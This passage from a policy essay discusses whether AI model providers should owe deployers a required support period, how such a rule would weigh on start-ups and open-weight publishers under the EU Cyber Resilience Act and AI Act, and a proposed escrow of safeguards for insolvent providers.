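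A large provider could afford either method, but a start-up without good automation might not be able to. If the rule drove small providers out of the market, deployers would have fewer alternatives and one provider's failure would affect more of them. EU legislators were already worried about regulatory burdens in 2026, when they postponed the high-risk duties and simplified some paperwork for smaller companies.

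Open-weight releases are harder to fit into such a rule. Their publishers can't patch copies that other people hold, and may earn nothing from them. If publishing a model created five years of liability, some developers would stop publishing models, and banks would lose one of their best fallbacks. The Cyber Resilience Act avoids part of this problem by excluding free software that isn't supplied commercially and by giving lighter duties to organisations that support open-source projects. The AI Act gives less relief, because its exemption from the written-agreement rule covers free and open-source tools and components but not general-purpose models.

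A required support period also doesn't help if the provider is insolvent and can't pay its engineers. A handover duty would work better if it required providers to place only their safeguards in escrow while they were financially healthy, and released them when fixes stopped. It could apply to companies that charge for models used in high-risk systems. Deployers would also need permission to make repairs without taking on all the legal duties of a provider. Publishers of free open-weight models could have a much smaller duty, such as stating clearly at release which safeguards deployers must add and that nobody has promised to update them.
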